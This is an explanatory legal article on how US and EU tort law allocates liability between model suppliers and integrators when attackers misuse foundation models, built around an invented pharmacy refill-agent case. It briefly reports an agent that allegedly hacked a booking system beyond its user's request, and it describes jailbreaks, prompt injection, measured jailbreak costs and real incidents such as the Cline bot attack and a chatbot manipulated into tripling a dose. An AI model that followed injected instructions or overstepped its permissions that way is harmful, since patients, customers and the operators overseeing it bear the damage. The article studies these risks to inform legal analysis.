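# Liability of foundation model providers and deployers for adversarial misuse

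## The companies in the chain, the attack and the basic rules of tort

Liability for the adversarial misuse of a foundation model is the legal duty to pay for harm that follows when somebody deliberately manipulates the model or a product that runs on it. A foundation model is a large AI model with broad training, which companies can adapt to many tasks, from answering customers to writing software. Several companies are usually involved between the model's training and the injury. The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer but often has no money or can't be identified. The injured person therefore sues the companies, and each has reasons to argue that another should pay.

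In the United States, liability for misuse is mostly a matter of tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for an injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern most of the risks of frontier AI until legislators pass something more comprehensive. The European Union has more legislation on the point but faces much the same difficulty, which the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila, in a report commissioned by Mozilla, calls by an old name, the "problem of many hands". Many firms contribute to one AI system, and the system is so opaque that it is hard to tell whose contribution failed.

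### The supply chain

The model supplier trains a foundation model and provides it to others; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. The integrator builds that model into a product or service and offers it to customers. The attacker deliberately manipulates the model or the product to cause harm or get help that the companies forbid. The victim may be the integrator's customer, the integrator itself, or someone with no connection to either company. One firm can hold two of these roles, as when a supplier sells its own chatbot to the public.

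How much each company can see and change depends on how the model reaches the integrator. Ramakrishnan writes that hosted access is the most common way at the frontier. The model stays on computers that the supplier controls, and the integrator's software exchanges text with it through a programming interface. The integrator never holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, and decides what to connect to the model, such as patient records, an email account or a payment system. The supplier can monitor the traffic for suspicious patterns, demand proof of identity before it opens certain capabilities, and cut a customer off.

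Some integrators rent the model, along with storage and computing, from a large cloud business that resells it, and they may have no direct dealings with the supplier. Whether the reseller or the supplier watches for abuse depends on their arrangement. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists four parties who may share responsibility for an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

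Fine-tuning is extra training on examples that the integrator chooses. Suppliers also offer it on hosted models, where the integrator gets its own version of the model but the supplier controls the process and can withdraw access to the result. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that such changes can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening the supplier's safety features. An integrator can do either by accident and may not know enough about the underlying model to notice, while the supplier cannot predict every change its customers will make. This complicates any rule that places the loss on whoever knew most about the danger, because foreseeing an accident may require both a pharmacy's knowledge of doses and a supplier's knowledge of how models fail.

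When a supplier releases downloadable weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines. The supplier then cannot monitor use or withdraw access, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Williams and colleagues think the risks from modification may be greater for such models. The supplier is also less exposed to some kinds of liability, since product liability generally requires commercial sale or distribution, and Ramakrishnan doubts that it would cover many free releases.

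The terms for these companies are easy to confuse because one company can fit more than one of them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act. A "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a pharmacy chain builds a refill agent on another company's model and runs it under the chain's own brand, the model supplier is the provider of the model. The chain is the provider of the system and, because it also uses the system, a deployer. The Act also defines a "downstream provider" as a company that integrates a model into an AI system. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026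 amendments, has the same three definitions.

American usage differs. Colorado's AI statute, as first passed in 2024, used "developer" for a company that builds an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one, and "deployer" for a company that uses a high-risk system. Anthropic calls the businesses that build on its models "operators", and Ramakrishnan borrows the word, but in the AI Act "operator" covers nearly everyone in the chain, including importers and distributors. "The provider is liable" can therefore mean different companies under different laws. "Model supplier" and "integrator" avoid this problem because they describe what a company did.

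### The attack

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for someone else. The *prompt injection* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term slightly more widely, as an attack that exploits the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. That definition would include a hostile message typed straight into a company's chatbot.

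For liability, the attack technique matters less than who is hurt and how. In some cases an outsider uses the integrated product to harm the company that runs it or that company's customers. The product itself then takes the final harmful step, such as sending the money, releasing the file or changing the dose. The victims usually have a relationship with the integrator, and the integrator chose what the product could do.

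In other cases the attacker is the user, who gets the model to give him help it should refuse and then harms someone else. The model supplies information or code, and the user decides to commit the crime. The victim is a stranger to both companies, and there may be no integrator if the user went straight to the supplier's own assistant. These victims have the harder claim, because they must persuade a court that the company owed a duty to people it could not identify, and that the criminal's own decision does not relieve the company of liability.

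Much AI harm involves no attacker. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The user did not ask for a break-in, so this looks like a malfunction. The first American lawsuits over foundation models also mostly concern chatbots that allegedly drove their own users toward suicide or delusion, rather than manipulation by outsiders. Lawyers therefore have to reason about adversarial misuse from older cases about car parts, stolen goods and unlocked doors.

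### The pharmacy case

Each rule will be tested on the same invented case. A pharmacy chain builds a prescription-refill agent on a supplier's hosted model and lets the agent change doses without a pharmacist's approval. An outsider sends a hostile message that makes the agent override the dose limits. Patients take the wrong doses and are injured, with total damages of $10 million. Nobody can find the attacker. The patients sue the chain and the model supplier.

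The case is less far-fetched than it would have been two years ago. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew certain prescriptions through an AI chatbot from Doctronic. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot checks the existing prescription against a national pharmacy database and can then send a renewal to a local pharmacy. In July doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to automate the process fully soon. The scale is small so far. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays company figures given to the state, which show 2,317 refill requests from January through September, fewer than 600 of them completed by the AI. The company also reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

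Unlike the AI in the invented pharmacy case, the AI in Utah's program may not change a dose. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from altering treatment plans, issuing new prescriptions or handling controlled or addictive drugs. Such limits matter because people can manipulate a model into giving unsafe answers. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that security researchers manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot, though not the Utah program, into tripling a painkiller dose, and that the company said it excludes controlled drugs from all its programs, whatever appears in a conversation. The facts of the pharmacy case do not specify how well each company's safeguards work, which is a separate subject.

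Two variants each change one thing. In the theft variant, the outsider's message makes the agent hand over money and patient data, and nobody is physically injured. In the stranger variant, there is no pharmacy. A user of a general AI assistant gets past its safeguards, obtains help it should have refused, and uses that help to injure someone he has picked out.

### Negligence

Negligence, or carelessness that causes harm, is the ordinary ground for a tort claim. Ramakrishnan argues that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The plaintiff (the person who sues) has to prove duty, breach, cause and damage.

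Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care in the first place. For physical injury this is usually the easy part, since courts normally start from the position that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of bodily harm must take reasonable care. The chain plainly owes such care to its own patients. The supplier has no contract with them, but that stopped being a general defense long ago. In MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916), New York's highest court upheld a verdict for a driver against a car maker, although he had bought the car from a dealer and another company had made the wheel that collapsed. (A separate rule on component suppliers may still help the model supplier.)

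Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss or purely emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under present doctrine, no one would be liable in negligence, which he calls a "remedial black-hole". He wants courts to widen the duty where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. In the theft variant, a customer who has lost money may therefore have no negligence claim for lack of a duty, however careless the companies were. The customer may have a better claim under contract or data-protection law.

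Breach is failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a pharmacist's approval of every dose change would cost the chain $150,000 a year and would remove the risk completely. If the yearly chance of a $10 million attack is 3%, the expected loss is $300,000 and leaving out the pharmacist is negligent. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 and it is not. If the pharmacist would catch only half of the bad doses, the benefit at 3% drops to $150,000, which exactly matches the cost. These numbers are made up, and a real jury would hear about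 reasonable care and probably not about algebra. They do show where the argument in court would lie: over how likely the attack was, and how much of the harm the missing precaution would have stopped.

Patients may struggle to prove breach because the companies hold the evidence. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without access to the underlying data. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar approach for models that behave in a clearly flawed way. Such an inference is less certain to succeed in the pharmacy case, because both companies can attribute the agent's behavior to the attacker.

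To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the harm is closely enough connected to the breach to be fairly the defendant's responsibility. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause or scope of liability. An injury can have more than one but-for cause. If a pharmacist would have stopped the doses, and a sturdier model would have ignored the message, then the chain and the supplier both meet the but-for test for the whole $10 million. Whether the attacker's crime breaks the connection is a question of proximate cause, and the companies are likely to fight hardest over it.

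Finally, damage is harm that the law compensates, including medical bills, lost earnings and pain. The patients can easily show damage. Someone who narrowly escapes harm has no claim, however reckless the company was.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even without proof that it was careless. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the standard example, and some scholars want to add advanced AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. An injured patient probably has a better chance under the law of defective products.

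The definitions come from a Restatement, a summary of the tort rules that American states have in common. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, publishes the Restatements. Each state has its own tort law, and a Restatement does not bind a court until the court adopts it, but judges often follow one. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998, recognizes three kinds of defect.

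A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, no matter how careful the maker was. The standard example is a bottle with a hairline crack. The category fits foundation models badly because the model that followed the attacker's instructions is the same one every other customer uses. Ramakrishnan thinks "manufacturing defect" is probably the wrong label for a model's egregious behavior.

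A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The defect affects the whole product line. The patients might argue that the chain should have designed its agent so that no dose could change without a pharmacist, or that the supplier should have trained a model that was harder to manipulate.

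A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence makes the product not reasonably safe. The patients might argue that the supplier should have told integrators not to give its model unsupervised control over anything dangerous. If the supplier did tell them, the patients could use that warning against any company in the chain that ignored it.

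Only the rule on manufacturing defects is fully strict. The tests for design and warnings depend on what was foreseeable and reasonable, so they are close to negligence. Many states also use an older test, based on the Restatement (Second) of 1965, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test can help a plaintiff who has no engineer to describe a better design.

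All of this applies only if the model is a product, and a hosted model may not be one, because nobody buys it or takes possession of it. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and if it is a service, ordinary negligence governs. The patients' lawyer would presumably plead both product liability and negligence against both companies and see which the judge allows.

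## What the model supplier and the integrator can each do to prevent misuse

Whichever claim the judge allows, the patients will have to show what each company could have done differently. With a hosted model, the supplier and the integrator each have safeguards that the other, for the most part, cannot operate.

### Who controls which safeguard

The supplier trains the model to refuse certain requests and can also train it to distrust instructions in the material it reads. It can run filters, often smaller AI models, that check the model's inputs and outputs. Hosting the model already lets the supplier monitor use, check customers' identities and cut customers off. Ramakrishnan adds that the supplier can watch for customers who try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. He calls these measures "decidedly imperfect" but thinks they still give substantial protection.

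The integrator decides what the agent may do. It can withhold a permission or require a person to approve each risky action. It can also check who is using the agent, add filters suited to its industry, and keep logs. Some of these safeguards are ordinary software, which keeps working after an attacker has manipulated the model. For example, a pharmacy's prescription system that rejects every dose above a fixed limit will do so whatever the model outputs. In the pharmacy case, the chain had no such check because the agent could override the limits.

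Utah's pilot program for AI prescription renewals covers 192 drugs, has physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and includes an automatic escalation protocol, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum. Ordinary software that enforces the drug list can block renewals of unlisted drugs however badly the model behaves, whereas the physicians' review protects patients only during the initial period.

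Applied to the pharmacy case, the safeguards would work roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Effect in the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Supplier | The model may ignore the hostile message |
| Filters | Supplier and integrator | A filter may block the message before the model reads it |
| Account checks | Supplier | Little, because the chain is a genuine customer |
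| Monitoring across customers | Supplier | The supplier may recognize an attack it has seen elsewhere |
| Suspension | Supplier | Stops further wrong doses, along with every legitimate refill |
| Limits on permissions | Integrator | The agent cannot change a dose at all |
| Human approval | Integrator | A pharmacist can reject the wrong dose |
| Identity checks on users | Integrator | The outsider may never reach the agent |
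| Logs | Integrator | The chain can find the affected patients and warn them |

The chain could have prevented the injuries on its own by withholding one permission. That may not have been cheaper than improving the model, since the chain would have to pay for a pharmacist's time at every refill, while the supplier can spread the cost of a more robust model over all its customers.

### What each company can see

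Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each company in an AI supply chain typically sees only the parts it manages, and that usually nobody sees the whole. The parts also affect one another, so a system prompt, a filter and a database can each work as intended and still produce a bad result together.

Because the supplier serves many companies, only it can notice when the same hostile message reaches a pharmacy chain, a bank and an airline in one week. But it doesn't know which dose is right for a given patient, whether a pharmacist will look at the output, or what happened after the text left its computers. The pharmacy chain knows these things about its own patients but can't see the messages the bank receives.

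Even a supplier that monitors all of its own traffic may see only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity seldom stays on one platform, and that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Each supplier may therefore see a fragment that looks harmless.

### What the supplier loses with fine-tuning and open weights

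When an integrator fine-tunes a hosted model, the supplier can still intervene, but only if it notices that the safeguards have weakened. Ramakrishnan cautions that not every organization has the monitoring capacity to notice this.

Even that chance is gone when the model's weights can be downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes two further problems in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Users can switch off any filters that came with the model, and the supplier cannot fix a weakness discovered later, because the copies are on other people's machines. If the pharmacy chain had built its agent on downloaded weights, it would have had to provide the filters and monitoring itself, and nobody would have been watching for the same attack at other companies.

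Before releasing the weights, a supplier can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning. It would not help in the pharmacy case, since a refill agent has to know about doses.

### Staged and identity-checked release

A supplier that keeps the weights can also choose who gets a new model first. It can widen access over time (a staged release) or give different users different levels of access (a structured release). Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic, which gave one powerful model to a restricted group, including organizations that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer questions on some sensitive topics. In its program for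 high-risk cybersecurity work, announced in February 2026, OpenAI asks individual users to verify their identity, lets businesses request access for whole teams, and admits some researchers by invitation.

These controls suit the stranger variant, where the dangerous person holds the account. They help much less in the pharmacy case, because the chain would pass any identity check and the outsider needs no account to attack through the chain's agent.

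Restricting access also becomes less effective as other models catch up. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, but a supplier can't keep a capability from attackers indefinitely by checking its own customers.

### How well safeguards hold

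AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the broadest official measurement. It is the product of two years of government-led testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI's staff posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests to one model. They found one for every system they tested.

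Some safeguards have become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to break the later one's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It also warns that even when a model answers, the answer may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

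Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects, however, and other safeguards were much weaker. Xander Davies of AISI gave comparable figures in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

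These results are a year old, and attackers' tools have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, is a newer comparison of four models. The researchers ran the same attacks against each model, using several hundred thousand automated prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one. For xAI's Grok 4.5, they estimated $58 for an attack that worked in every domain and $24 for one that worked in cyber alone. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. They found no universal jailbreak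 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI says that the two stronger models are not certified secure. The researchers held back some attacks, and their figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful jailbreaks tenfold. A court may find it more useful that every weakness they found has a known defense that other developers already use in their products.

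Both sets of tests concern users who ask a model for dangerous help, as in the stranger variant. They provide little evidence of how often an outsider could get a refill agent to act against its own patients, which depends on the integrator's permissions and checks as well as on the model. The closest evidence is the test of Doctronic's public chatbot, but it provides no success rate. Axios reported in March 2026 that the security firm Mindgard had alerted Doctronic in January, and that the researchers said the flaws persisted.

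### Three cases of deliberate misuse

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, using the coding agent Claude Code to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of successful intrusions. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers had deceived the model about the purpose of that work, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, told the authorities, and notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate. It then improved its filters for cyber misuse.

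This case had no separate integrator, because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product. Apart from the attackers, only Anthropic and the targets could have stopped the intrusions. Anthropic noticed the intrusions, but only after some of the harm had happened.

In later cases the attackers used other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole API keys from the company's customers and used them to run attacks. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the supplier. The thieves used one key for about three weeks, and a lone political hacker worked for a month using only stolen keys. This activity appeared to the supplier to come from the keys' rightful owners. In another case an outsider manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the keys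 that the vendor used to access several suppliers' models.

Responsibility is harder to assign here. The customers could have guarded their keys better, and the supplier might have noticed sooner that a customer's behavior had changed. Anthropic says that it disrupted the activity in each case and stresses that nobody broke into its own systems. The claim about its systems is true as far as anyone knows, and it would also help Anthropic's defense if the company were sued. Anthropic's monitoring does not catch everything. For example, the company first identified one propaganda operation after a tip from an outside investigative group.

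The closest real parallel to the pharmacy case involves Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool and used a bot running on Anthropic's technology to sort incoming bug reports. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the bot had broad permissions, and any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could trigger it. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, publicly disclosed the weakness on February 9, 2026. Eight days later, an unknown attacker exploited it to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's software, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

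That version installed a second AI agent on users' machines without their consent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that the added program was a legitimate open-source project and that no malicious code reached users. Cline replaced the release and revoked the stolen publishing credential after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Either a model that ignored the hostile instructions or narrower permissions would have stopped the attack, and only Cline could set the permissions.

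### Foreseeability and fault

Neither company in the pharmacy case could now credibly claim that it had no reason to expect an attack. Suppliers publish accounts of misuse, and a government laboratory has broken every system it tested. Integrators have also been warned. Anthropic tells customers to protect AI keys and agent connections as seriously as any other production credentials. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, shared some of their findings on real attacks with Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, without requiring it to foresee the details. After the news about Doctronic in March 2026, both companies had a fairly specific warning that a dose could be manipulated.

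The published cases don't show how likely such an attack was. Anthropic says it publishes notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, and nobody outside the companies knows how many attacks they blocked or missed. A jury would have to estimate the probability of harm, the P in Learned Hand's formula, from the chain's own logs and the experience of similar businesses.

A successful attack is also weak evidence of carelessness. If experts can break every model, a supplier that took every reasonable precaution will still have some jailbreaks. The patients would do better to show that the supplier lacked a specific defense that its competitors already used, and that this defense would probably have stopped the message. FAR.AI's comparison is promising evidence that some models lacked such a defense, but it doesn't establish that the defense would probably have stopped the message. Whether a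 missing safeguard makes the model legally defective is a separate question.

The patients also generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect, under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and similar rules in many states. A court may admit that evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. Earlier warnings are more useful to the patients. If a researcher had told the chain in January that its agent could change doses without approval, and the chain had left that permission in place until the attack in March, the patients would have a much stronger case on breach than the attack alone could give them.

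## When the supplier of a component answers for the finished product

Even if the patients find a safeguard that competing suppliers used and this one did not, the supplier can still argue that it provided only a part and that the pharmacy chain built the product that changed the doses. Makers of valves, furnaces, silicone and asbestos fiber have made the same argument, which American courts address with the component parts doctrine. Under that doctrine, a supplier is generally responsible for its part, while the company that assembles the product is responsible for the whole. The doctrine comes from product liability law, so a court would probably first ask whether a model is a product.

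### Is a model a product?

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity, qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. A hosted model is not tangible, but the electricity example supports the patients' argument, since customers also receive electricity through a wire and pay for what they use.

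Under the Restatement, courts should consider the reasons for strict liability when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) lists these reasons as mass production and marketing, difficulty of proof, deterrence and the spreading of losses. Courts that reasoned this way decided that a scuba class and a one-of-a-kind swimming pool were not products, but that mass-produced navigation charts were. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks a mass-marketed model such as ChatGPT resembles the charts. An agent fine-tuned on one law firm's work may be more like a service.

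That distinction gives an odd result in the pharmacy case. The supplier's model would be a product because many companies rent it in the same form, while the chain's refill agent might be a service because the chain had it built once for its own use. The chain's patients would have some reason to object, since they all deal with the same agent and nobody tailored it to any of them.

Courts have also long refused to treat ideas and information as products. Sharkey describes a case in which people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court dismissed their product liability claims against the publisher because their complaint was about the book's ideas and expression. This would be a serious obstacle in the stranger variant, where the assistant supplies information and a person acts on it. It is less of an obstacle in the pharmacy case, where the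 agent changes a dose itself, much as a faulty machine would.

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether a chatbot app was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death. The court noted that judges had disagreed about whether social media platforms were products, and that a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app for drivers as one after a driver hit a pedestrian. It held that the chatbot app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

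McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, report more suits of this kind, including new ones against Google and OpenAI. They note that California's Superior Court grouped a set of cases in February 2026 under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", and take this as a further sign that judges are open to the theory. The title is weak evidence, since it is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The social media litigation may be a better guide to what juries will do. A California court held in 2023 that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms.

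The patients can therefore sue for negligence if the judge decides that the model is a service. The supplier could still make its component argument, at least in California, where courts apply the doctrine to negligence claims as well as strict liability claims.

### What § 5 requires

Section 5 of the same Restatement contains the component rule. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Supreme Court of Tennessee found that every court to face the question had adopted the doctrine, and it accepted § 5 as an accurate statement of Tennessee law. A company that sells a component is liable for harm that the finished product does to people or property if either of these is true:

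- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm (§ 5(a)).
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm (§ 5(b)).

A seller that took part in the integration can thus be liable for a component with nothing wrong with it.

McArthur Davis, the plaintiff in the Tennessee case, worked on a line of metal presses in a microwave-oven factory. Komatsu had made the presses, each of which had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that shut the line down if anything interrupted it. The factory's layout put a robot inside the area that the last press's beam protected, so the line could run only with that beam switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Davis's own expert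 said he was criticizing the line, not the press as a separate machine. The Tennessee court decided only what the rule was, because a federal court had sent it that question and kept the rest of the case. But the facts illustrate the sort of dispute § 5 is meant for, in which a buyer arranges its system so that a part's safeguard no longer protects anyone.

According to the comments to § 5, it would be "unjust and inefficient" to hold the seller of a sound part liable merely because a buyer used it badly. The seller would have to examine a product it had no role in developing, and learn enough to review the decisions of the company already responsible for it. Some courts have also worried that suppliers would need an expert in every customer's line of business. A model supplier would have to employ people who understand pharmacy, banking and air travel, and they would still know less about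 a customer's product than the customer does.

The comments go further for sophisticated buyers. If such a buyer uses a component for a special purpose it is unsuited to, the seller need not warn the buyer or the eventual consumers about the resulting danger. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* summarizes the general position that a supplier must warn about the risks of its own product, but usually not about those of the systems that contain it. This distinction is workable in the pharmacy case, though imperfect. A model's tendency to obey hostile instructions is a risk of the model in any product, while the agent's unchecked power over doses comes from the chain's design.

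According to the comments, a seller can "substantially participate" by designing a part to perform specifically in the buyer's product, by helping to change the product so that it can accept the part, or by playing a substantial role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count. Providing only technical services or advice about the part does not count either.

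Courts have been fairly strict about what counts as substantial participation in a product's design. A federal court in Tennessee held that a furnace maker was not liable when a worker fell into an open pit left around its furnace, because the maker had not designed the installation, even though it knew how the foundry planned to install the furnace. Another federal court decided that developing a car's seats together with the carmaker was not enough to count as substantial participation.

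A California appeals court reached the opposite result, allowing a factory worker's claim against the maker of a bin to continue. She was cleaning the bin when her arm caught in a rotating shaft above it. The maker had designed the bin for that exact spot, and its designer had visited the factory without noticing the shaft. A supplier may not be liable just for knowing the buyer's plan, but it can be liable for helping to fit a component into a dangerous place, even if it overlooks the danger.

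### Danger from a combination of products

The model supplier would probably rely on *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which the Supreme Court of California considered equipment that became dangerous only after someone else added asbestos. Crane supplied valves and Warren supplied pumps for the steam systems of Navy warships. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs aboard one of these ships from 1965 to 1967, at least 20 years after the companies delivered the equipment. He breathed dust from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had made, and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. His family argued that Crane and Warren could foresee the danger.

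The court ruled for the companies. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. Foreseeability alone is not enough, the court said, because a maker of matches might then have to warn people about lighting dynamite.

The supplier could argue that, like the valve maker in *O'Neil*, it made only a component, and that the chain added the dangerous permission. The patients would cite an earlier case that the *O'Neil* court distinguished. A worker had breathed toxic dust while grinding metal with power tools. The dust came from the metal and from other companies' abrasive discs, but the toolmakers had a duty to warn because the tools had no use other than such grinding and their motion released the dust.

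A foundation model lies somewhere between the valve and the grinder. Like the valve, it has many uses in which this danger never arises. But the valves did nothing to release the asbestos, whereas the model in the pharmacy case followed the hostile message and changed the dose, which a permission alone could not have done. The patients' comparison to the grinder is therefore the better one, as long as they can show that a weakness in the model, and not just the chain's instructions to it, made the attack work.

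In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem with a different fact. The pumps, blowers and turbines in that case needed asbestos to work as intended, although their makers delivered much of the equipment without it. By six votes to three, the Court held that a product's manufacturer has a duty to warn when:

1. its product requires the incorporation of a part;
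2. it knows, or has information that should tell it, that the combined product will probably be dangerous when people use it as intended; and
3. it has no grounds for thinking that users will recognize the danger themselves.

The Court refused to impose a duty to warn about every foreseeable combination, because manufacturers would have to imagine countless uses and would bury users in warnings. It also rejected the "bare-metal defense", which would have shielded the equipment makers from any liability for asbestos that the Navy added. The decision governs only maritime cases, so a state court hearing the patients' claim need not follow it, but courts in New York and Maryland had already taken a similar approach.

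Sharkey applies the decision to AI by comparing an image generator to the turbine. If the generator's maker learns that people are fine-tuning it on child sexual abuse material, she suggests, the maker may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards. This extends the decision considerably. The turbines needed asbestos, while an image generator works without illegal fine-tuning, and the Court said that a foreseeable combination was not enough. A plaintiff who can prove that the maker actually knew about the misuse may do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

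The Supreme Court's three conditions fit the pharmacy chain better than the model supplier. A refill agent cannot work without a model, the chain has reason to know that outsiders can manipulate models, and most patients would not suspect this. The Court also thought that a product's maker, which knows what the finished product does, would often be better placed to warn than the maker of a part. In a footnote, it left open whether the parts maker might also have to warn.

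### Warnings that pass through the integrator

A supplier often has no contact with the people who use the finished product. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the California Supreme Court explained when a supplier may rely on the buyer to warn them. Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb handled Johns-Manville pipe at work between 1969 and 1979, and doctors diagnosed his mesothelioma in 2011. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. The trial judge then ruled for Special Electric, which had argued that it did not need to warn such an expert buyer.

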